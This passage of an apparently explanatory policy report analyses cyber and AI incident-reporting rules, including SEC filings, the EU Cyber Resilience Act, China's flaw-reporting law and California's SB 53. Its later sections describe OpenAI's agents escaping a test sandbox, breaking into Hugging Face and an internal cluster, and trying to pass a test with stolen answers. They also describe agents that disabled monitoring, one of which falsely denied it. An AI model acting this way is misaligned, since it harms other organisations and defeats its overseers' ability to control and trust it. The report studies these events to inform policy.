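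The SEC's March 2022 draft would also have required companies to state whether the incident was still going on, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem. Many companies objected that this could help attackers, and the SEC dropped these items from the final list. It also exempted companies from giving specific or technical information about their planned response, security systems, networks or possible vulnerabilities "in such detail as would impede" their response or repairs.

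A filing must therefore disclose that an attack happened and what its impact was. It can usually leave out indicators of compromise, the flaw and the exploit. An investor can estimate the cost of an attack without these details, but another company's security team could do little with such a filing except watch for further news.

Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, called her dissent "Harming Investors and Helping Hackers". She feared that even a filing that left out technical details, such as software flaws, would tell attackers how much the victim knew and how worried it was. An extortionist who reads that the break-in has stopped a company's production can demand more money, and one who reads that the company expects no serious effect may try to do more damage.

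In June 2024, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that handles company filings, said that the agency's cyber incident reporting rule does not stop a company from privately telling suppliers, customers or other possible victims more than it has filed. The company must still obey the ordinary rules against giving selected investors an advantage. A company that has been attacked can therefore publish a short notice and give fuller technical information to people who can act on it.

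### The national-security delay and F5

A company can postpone its filing only if the US Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a final extension for national security can add up to 60 more, for a total of 120. An attack that used a zero-day might qualify, since the Justice Department's guidelines say a delay may be justified if, for example, the attackers used a technique that has no well-known remedy.

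AT&T was the first company known to have received permission to delay disclosure. It learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It told the public in July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay.

F5's case is more instructive for AI developers because the hackers stole technical secrets. F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that large organisations use to direct and protect traffic to their websites and applications. On 9 August 2025, it learned that hackers working for a government had broken into its systems and kept their access for a long time. They had copied parts of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws F5 had not yet fixed or announced, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

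On 12 September, the Justice Department allowed F5 to delay disclosure. F5 filed its notice on 15 October, 67 days after discovering the break-in. The same day, it released fixes for 44 vulnerabilities, and CISA gave federal agencies a week to install the most urgent ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also published advice.

The delay let F5 announce the breach and release the fixes together, as happens in coordinated disclosure of a single flaw. If F5 had given notice in August, every attacker would have learned that BIG-IP contained unrepaired flaws before customers could install the fixes. But the intruders already had the details, and for those two months most customers did not know that a capable attacker could be preparing to use them. They therefore had no reason to restrict access to their BIG-IP machines or search their records. F5 said that none of the stolen flaws was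 critical and that it knew of no attacks using them. If that is right, waiting probably did customers little harm, though a company is least likely to know about quiet attacks.

In its public filing, F5 described the impact to investors but did not identify the flaws or explain how the intruders had got in. Bloomberg reported that the company gave customers a guide to finding Brickstorm, malicious software associated with Chinese hackers.

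### A ransomware group reports its victim

Criminals tried to use the SEC rule before it had taken effect. In November 2023, the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, stole data from MeridianLink, which supplies software to banks and credit unions. MeridianLink did not negotiate to the group's satisfaction, so ALPHV filed a complaint through the SEC's website, accusing the company of failing to report the theft within four business days. The group then posted images of the complaint on the site where it threatens its victims.

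The complaint was wrong about the law, because companies did not have to comply until 18 December, more than a month after the theft. Even if the rule had applied, the four days would have started when MeridianLink decided the incident was material, whereas ALPHV counted from the break-in. MeridianLink said the disruption had been minimal and it had found no sign that the intruders had reached its main production systems, which suggests it might not have had to file at all.

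The episode still revealed a weakness in public reporting duties. Ransomware groups make money by threatening to expose their victims, and a legal deadline gives them another threat. In May 2025, five US banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, partly for this reason. They also argued that early publication undermines confidential reports to the authorities. But the rule can also weaken the threat of exposure, because a company that has already filed an honest notice is harder to blackmail. One failed complaint is too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

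### How informative the filings are

Many of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 reported incidents that they did not consider material. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had read some senior employees' email, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations. Companies may have filed early because they feared punishment for filing late. In May 2024, Gerding warned that investors could misread such notices, and asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. They could report others under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements, and many companies then did so. Anyone who counts attacks from the filings therefore has to search both items, and a fall in Item 1.05 notices after that month is not evidence that attacks became less common.

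The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the first year of filings and found that companies reported 60% more cyber incidents than before the rule. They disclosed 78% of incidents within eight days of discovery, which is quick given that the rule's deadline starts only once a company decides an incident is material. Fewer than one in ten disclosures described a material impact. The rule seems to have produced more notices, and fairly prompt ones, but most contained little of the information investors were supposed to get about what the attack would cost.

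Part of the reason is that a company often doesn't know in the first week what an intruder took. OpenAI took more than a month to correct its explanation of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amendments can fill the gaps, but a reader then has to piece the account together from several documents.

Lawyers also have reason to keep notices short, and the SEC has sent mixed signals about whether that is safe. In October 2024, it fined four technology companies a total of nearly $7 million for misleading investors about how the SolarWinds hackers had affected them. These cases concerned statements made before the 2023 rule. Unisys had described the risk of an attack as hypothetical, though it knew it had been attacked twice. Mimecast, an email security company, had not disclosed what kind of code the hackers took or how many encrypted passwords and keys they had accessed. Peirce and another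 commissioner, Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought some of these details did not matter to investors and predicted that companies would respond by filling their notices with trivia. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its separate case against SolarWinds.

Filings have been even less informative about AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the SEC filings of the companies that supplied or used those systems. They could compare filings from before and after for 1,901 incidents. They used AI models to sort incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

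The companies' regular filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include attacks on AI systems as well as errors, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In almost half of the valid matches, the warning was only a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies revised their warnings to reflect what had happened after only 1% of the incidents, and they themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

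Few of these incidents were break-ins, so the figures do not measure compliance with the cyber rule, but they do help explain its limits. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that US law defines materiality by what a reasonable investor would consider important. If an AI company's agent damages someone else's server at little cost to the company, the company may have nothing to file, even if the details would help other possible victims.

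### Share prices and the temptation to stay silent

Companies have a financial incentive to say little about attacks. The best-known estimate of that incentive predates the SEC rule. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that US companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and others later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of the news when the company had disclosed the attack, and by about 3.6% when an outsider had revealed it.

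Amir, Levi and Livne think managers disclosed the milder attacks and hid the severe ones, which would have hurt the share price whether or not they were disclosed. They therefore don't read the $290 million difference as money a company saves by disclosing. From the share price reactions to disclosed and hidden attacks, they estimated that managers tended to disclose an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened.

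The estimate depends on a model of how managers and investors behave. Investors may also punish concealment itself, because it makes them doubt the company's other statements. The study could include only hidden attacks that eventually came out, so its sample may overstate or understate how serious hidden attacks were, depending on whether the ones that stayed secret were milder or worse.

The SEC rule counters this incentive by making it illegal to stay silent about a material attack, but disclosure can still hurt a company's share price. F5's shares lost more than 10% of their value the day after it disclosed its breach, though some of that fall reflected damage the hackers had already done rather than the disclosure itself. Advance warning may soften the reaction. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others, which found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when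 the company had already disclosed the risks involved.

There is direct evidence that victims often keep quiet when reporting is voluntary. In 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware group, and watched its attacks for months. The bureau compared the group's own list of victims with the reports it had received and found that only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. Unlike most counts, this one does not depend on victims coming forward. It covers only one criminal group, though, and companies may be more open about attacks that don't involve a ransom.

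### Whether disclosure attracts attackers

Allmendinger and colleagues cite two studies in which companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches. The most likely explanation is that companies at greater risk wrote more about it. In 2011, SEC guidance led companies to mention cyber risk regardless of how exposed they were, and the link then weakened. If the warnings had been attracting attackers, more warnings should have maintained or strengthened the link.

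One of these studies, by Tawei Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Ulmer, also looked at what the warnings contained. Companies that described steps to reduce the risk were less likely to have a breach later than those that described only the danger. This is some evidence against the fear that any mention of security helps attackers, although well-protected companies also have more steps to describe, which could explain the difference.

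All of this evidence concerns warnings about what might happen. A notice about an actual attack instead shows criminals which company's defences have just failed. If that company is attacked again, the notice may have attracted the attackers, or the company may have remained an easy target for the same reasons as before. To find out which, researchers would need to compare companies with similar breaches and defences, only some of which had filed. The honeypot studies and the alert records from 960 firms can't answer this question, because they tracked attacks on published software flaws, and SEC filings don't normally mention flaws.

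### A central store of unfixed flaws

The problem is more acute under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act because it requires companies to report flaws as well as incidents. The law covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices. It came into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 (Heuking, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

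Once a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw, it must report the flaw through a single online platform run by ENISA, whether or not a fix exists. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the report goes automatically to ENISA and the manufacturer's national CSIRT, which then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. The law also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the problem and what users can do about it.

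In October 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the text, more than 50 security experts published an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a constantly updated database of software with unfixed flaws. Criminals or foreign spies might steal it, and the agencies themselves might use it for surveillance. They also feared that rushed reports would interrupt researchers' private work with manufacturers. They wanted manufacturers to wait until a fix was available and then report within 72 hours.

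Attackers have stolen records of software flaws before. In 2015, Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had broken into the private part of its bug-tracking system and used a flaw found there to attack users of its Firefox browser. The hackers who broke into F5 took its notes on unrepaired flaws. A store of flaws covering most products sold in the EU would be worth more effort to steal than these, which each covered one company's products.

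The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but reduced the danger somewhat. The duty covers only flaws already under attack, so at least one attacker already knows about each flaw in the store. The first warning can be very brief, and the 72-hour notice need only describe the flaw and the exploit in general terms. ENISA adds that a CSIRT may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, which a separate EU regulation defines. Other attackers could still learn from the store. In the inequality for sharing a detail, the added harm would come from attackers who had not yet found the flaw, and it could be large if the first attacker had been using the flaw against only a few chosen targets.

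Evidence of how well the system works is only beginning to emerge. The platform was live by mid-September, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The day before the duty began, Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release from Germany's digital industry association, said that only three in ten companies were prepared. That figure measures readiness, not how many companies have since failed to report. By 1 December, the German government had made a first assessment, which found that reports were moving through the system but that problems remained with testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Less than three months of operation is also too short to judge the experts' main fear, because a theft of reports from the platform might take much longer to discover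 than to carry out.

### China's 48-hour rule

China has a longer record of compulsory reporting to the state. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products, a broad category of software and hardware, have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Unlike the European duty, the rule applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. Under the same rule, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

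An early case showed that the authorities took the rule seriously. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found an extremely serious flaw in Log4j, software used in a vast number of applications, and reported it privately to its volunteer maintainers, following the norms of coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed the ministry.

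In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced what happens to the reports. They found that the ministry's database shares information with other government bodies, including one that passes it to the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations abroad. They showed that unfixed flaws can reach state hackers by this route, but did not identify particular flaws that had done so and were then used in attacks.

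Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that hackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and that this probably reflected the first full year of China's reporting rule. The timing fits, but the rise has other possible explanations. In 2018, China discouraged its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests, which kept more of their discoveries at home. Security companies may also have become better at noticing zero-days.

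The Chinese evidence suggests that a government may use reported flaws for its own purposes, as the European experts warned, but it includes no example of their other concern, an outsider stealing the collected reports. China's rule is also broader than Europe's, and its security services face few outside checks. European governments have hacking agencies too, so how much the risk differs in Europe depends partly on how strictly each CSIRT keeps its reports away from them.

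### Whether attacks or harm fell

Researchers can measure how many reports companies make, how quickly they make them and what the reports contain. It is much harder to tell whether mandatory reporting has reduced attacks, because the rules also change how many attacks companies report. The 60% rise in incidents reported to the SEC could mean more attacks, more openness or a lower threshold for reporting. If attacks fell by a fifth while the share that companies reported doubled, the number of reports would still rise by 60%.

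Data breach notification laws, which are older, provide better evidence on harm. In 2003, California became the first US state to require organisations to tell people when a breach had exposed their personal data, and other states followed in different years. This allowed Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti to compare identity theft in states that had such a law with states that did not yet have one, using consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

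The modest effect is plausible because many thieves get personal details in other ways, such as stealing a wallet, and some people ignore the letters. The study could not show how much of the reduction came from people watching their accounts and how much from companies improving their security to avoid having to send letters. Complaints to the Commission are also an imperfect measure, since a new law may make people more aware of identity theft and more likely to report it, which would hide part of any benefit.

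The notices needed very little technical information to have this effect. A person who learns that a company has lost their bank details can ask the bank for a new card without knowing which server the hackers broke into. Telling people how an attack affects them is unlikely to teach attackers anything, and it is the kind of disclosure with the best evidence of reducing harm.

Publicity can improve a company's conduct in other fields too. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries fell after mine owners had to include safety records in their financial filings. The effect of cyber filings could well be smaller, because mine owners can prevent many injuries by spending more on safety, while companies have less control over the outcome when they face a determined intruder.

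To test the newer rules, researchers will need counts of attacks that don't depend on the reports. Insurance claims and records seized from criminal groups, like those the FBI obtained from Hive, could help. Agencies that collect reports under confidential regimes such as CIRCIA and the Cyber Resilience Act may hold the best data on whether warnings reached other companies in time to stop an attack. Outsiders can check this only if the agencies publish totals or let researchers study the reports.

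## What AI laws require, and why developers stay silent or speak

Legislators wrote most general cyber rules with stolen data and interrupted services in mind. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents", a term that covers very few attacks.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that these laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four categories:

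| Category | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accessed, altered or copied a frontier model's weights without permission, and this led to death or bodily injury. |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk came about and caused harm. |
| Loss of control | The developer lost control of a frontier model, and this caused death or bodily injury. |
| Deception | A frontier model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. |

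A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

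In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

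On California's form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete it by saying little more than that the incident happened and what its impact was. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. The Office may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

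Attackers would learn almost nothing from such a report, even if it leaked. But it would not help many defenders either. SB 53 doesn't require the developer or the Office to warn victims, other developers or the makers of flawed software.

### Stolen weights when nobody is hurt

Suppose thieves copied the weights of a frontier model from Alder AI, the invented developer. Alder would have to tell California only if the theft led to death, injury, or harm on the catastrophic scale. An injury might come a year later, when someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital. Alder's 15 days to report would start only when it discovered this, and by then the thieves could have passed the weights to anyone.

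This is odd, because SB 53 also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. They need not tell the state when that protection fails. Alder could lawfully say nothing, but it could be penalized for claiming that its weights were still secure, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

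An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any theft or escape of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed the next attempt, SB 53, only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry opposition.

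### Whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion

Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena, both lawyers writing days after OpenAI's admission, therefore considered only the deception category. By their analysis, an incident must meet three elements to qualify.

For the incident to count, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might qualify as deception. But they might simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena add that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

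The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and a hacking test has a different purpose.

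Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this element is the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion that causes limited financial harm is far less severe than mass injury. They conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report, but they do not treat the matter as settled.

The opposing argument is reasonable. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. Under the deception category, an incident must also demonstrate greater risk, which it can do without causing mass harm. The August reports strengthened this argument by revealing that the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A regulator would still have to show that the agents had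 deceived OpenAI as well as disobeyed it, and that an attack on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage had become materially more likely.

A later case fits the category better. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. ABC News reported that one of them then falsely denied doing so. This looks much more like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, and it did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour, although the doubt about catastrophic risk remains.

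Even if the law had applied in July, it would have added little to what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. On 20 July, the company connected its agents with the attack, so its report would have been due by 4 August. It told the public on 21 July, in more detail than the form requires. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

A broader reporting duty might have made a difference earlier. If OpenAI had been obliged to report agents reaching the internet without permission, it would have had to report by mid-June what its staff saw in late May. Staff discovered the takeover of its Artifactory server on 5 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report on the takeover would have been due by 20 July, a week after Hugging Face removed the intruders. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in.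 But for that report to help, the official reading it would have needed to see a danger to other companies that OpenAI's own leaders had missed.

### Rules in Europe and proposals in Washington

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

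The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report:

| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

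Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They should identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which is far more than California requires.

Under the code, Alder would have to report stolen weights within five days even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. The Act's definition does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a company that had not signed the code could argue that it need not report a theft that had caused no further harm.

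OpenAI also had more reason to report the July intrusion under the code than under California's law, because the code counts cyberattacks among the breaches that a model may cause. OpenAI could have replied that the Act generally does not cover testing and development before a model goes on sale. That argument is stronger for the unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, but Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the EU share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

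The United States has no equivalent federal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worries that regulation would hold back development. The largest developers prefer one set of rules to several. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that Congress should base a single national regime on the approaches states have already adopted.

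Copying the state definition into federal law would also copy its gaps. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complained that one proposed federal framework left "critical safety incident" and other key terms unclear. It compared this with CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. A good federal rule could replace part of the state system without another fight, because SB 53 lets California accept federal reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

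### Why OpenAI kept quiet in 2023

Where the law does not require companies to report an attack, they decide for themselves whether to disclose it. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum and copied details about the design of the company's technologies, but did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at a company meeting that April.

According to the New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, the executives decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. They did not inform the FBI.

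OpenAI's customer-related reason for staying silent is fairly strong, since customers didn't need to change anything. Its judgement about national security is harder to defend, because it decided without help from law enforcement that the hacker was not working for a foreign government, and design details would be valuable to a rival state no matter who first stole them. Few outsiders knew about the breach, so nobody could check that judgement or ask whether security had improved.

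Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, who called the dismissal politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal, disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

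The same breach would probably not require a public announcement today. It involved no model weights or injuries, so the state AI laws would not apply. The EU code might not apply either, because the breach exposed staff discussions rather than a model. Voluntary commitments have not clearly filled the gap. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) reported finding no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

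### Whether candour creates legal exposure

After the July intrusion, state attorneys general relied on their general powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California also issued subpoenas, then sued the company on 16 November.

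Most of the wrongdoing alleged in California's suit against OpenAI does not consist of disclosing anything. Other developers might still read the suit as a warning not to be candid, since OpenAI had published long reports and California then used some of the company's findings against it. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

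California's central allegation is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Because the allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct, the company could have faced the same claim if it had kept quiet and someone else had exposed the incident. Exposure was quite likely, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

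California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that tests were run under strict control and constant oversight. Any liability would come from those earlier assurances, and admitting the attack did not make them misleading. A cautious lawyer might still advise companies to promise less. SB 53 limits this tactic by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

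Disclosure does add risk, because it supplies evidence. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint's introduction includes that number. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure about disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Such disclosures help the state prove what OpenAI knew and decide what to ask for next.

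But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of being too secretive. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, although that count may define incidents differently from the 80. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

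A developer's temptation to stay silent depends heavily on whether anyone else would find out. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost Alder $2 million in legal fees and lost sales, while being caught hiding it would cost $10 million. If q is the chance of being caught, silence is cheaper when

q × $10 million < $2 million

or when q is below 20%. If Alder's agents broke into another company, the victim would investigate, and the chance would probably be higher than that. If they escaped from a test but touched only Alder's own machines, it might be 5%. So companies have the strongest reason to hide near misses, which may be the most useful incidents to learn about because nobody has been hurt yet.

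### Whether threat reports are marketing

Developers also have reasons to speak. OpenAI, Anthropic and others regularly publish threat reports, which describe how criminals and governments have tried to misuse their models. Many security professionals suspect that these reports are advertisements. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, largely agrees that the motive is commercial. Potential buyers of AI hesitate because of worries about trust, and a threat report assures them that the developer detected the misuse, stopped it and added protections.

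Critics also complain about what the reports leave out. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a Chinese state group had used Claude to automate much of a hacking campaign. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that its techniques were already familiar and detectable. The report showed that Claude was powerful enough to interest spies, but it gave readers little they could use to search their own systems.

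Forrester replies that a report can serve its publisher and still be useful. Only the companies that run the models can supply this evidence, because only they can see how attackers use them. Even the finding that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods helps defenders decide what to prepare for. Forrester also thinks that each detailed report pressures other companies to publish theirs.

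The reply is persuasive about individual reports but does not solve the problem of selection. If companies choose what to publish, readers will probably hear more about outsiders misusing a model than about a developer's own agents escaping, because catching misuse makes the developer look vigilant and an escape makes it look careless. Taken together, voluntary threat reports are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often developers fail.

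Even an admission of failure can promote a product. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) raised both possibilities two days after OpenAI's July announcement. California argues in its complaint that OpenAI's statements evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was a foreseeable result of the company's own decisions. A story about an astonishingly capable model makes a company look better than one about a poorly supervised test. Readers can judge such an account partly by whether it includes unflattering facts, such as the dates of missed warnings. OpenAI left these out of its July post but included them in its August report.

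### Lower thresholds for reporting

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September, he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

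OpenAI's proposal may fit what happened in July too closely. The incidents it describes are attacks on third parties, so it leaves out the theft of a developer's model weights. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls. These protections could help prevent agents from taking over the developer's own systems, but they would not require the developer to report a takeover. A developer can also monitor its systems without telling anyone outside the company what it finds.

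Arnold and Llerena go further, arguing that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They argue that deception should be enough to trigger a report but should not be required, because it may take an investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive. More generally, they would base the duty to report on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure.

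The rules would treat the attacks described so far quite differently:

| Event | State AI laws | EU code | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days | Report |
| The 2023 break-in at OpenAI's staff forum | No report | Probably no report | Possibly, as a security failure |
| The July break-in at Hugging Face | Arguably no report | Probably a report | Report |
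| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster | Unclear | Possibly a report | Report |

A lower threshold would produce more reports, and an agency that receives too many may overlook the important ones. Judging by OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control, a large developer would probably file dozens of reports, which a small office could read. A vague duty to report anything surprising could produce many more. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have limited power to adjust the categories, so that developers can stop reporting familiar events and start reporting new ones.

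### Confidential and combined reports

To keep the burden down, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report many incidents periodically and only the most severe ones rapidly. If a full report would distract staff from stopping an attack, the law could require a simple notice first and the details later. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies don't suffer for looking hard for problems and finding them.

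Confidentiality makes it easier to give the government technical details that would help attackers if published. It does much less to hold the company or the agency accountable, because outsiders cannot check whether either acted on a report. Anonymity may also offer little protection when only a handful of companies train the largest models. If California's yearly summary described agents that had escaped from a hacking test and attacked a platform for sharing datasets, readers would know which company was involved.

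Confidential reports can also fail to reach people who could use them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because federal agencies are better placed to handle national security threats. They want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

Few of the answers that Arnold and Llerena wanted from OpenAI need to be confidential. Attackers would learn little from how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected or when it planned to restart testing. A detailed description of the sandbox could help someone trying to escape from a similar one, but a developer could give that description to the regulator in confidence and publish the rest.

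### Legal protection and powers to investigate

SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not bar the state from using them against the company. A limit like CIRCIA's on using reports for enforcement would reduce the cost of disclosure. If it cut Alder's cost from $2 million to $1 million, silence would be cheaper only when the chance of being caught was below 10%.

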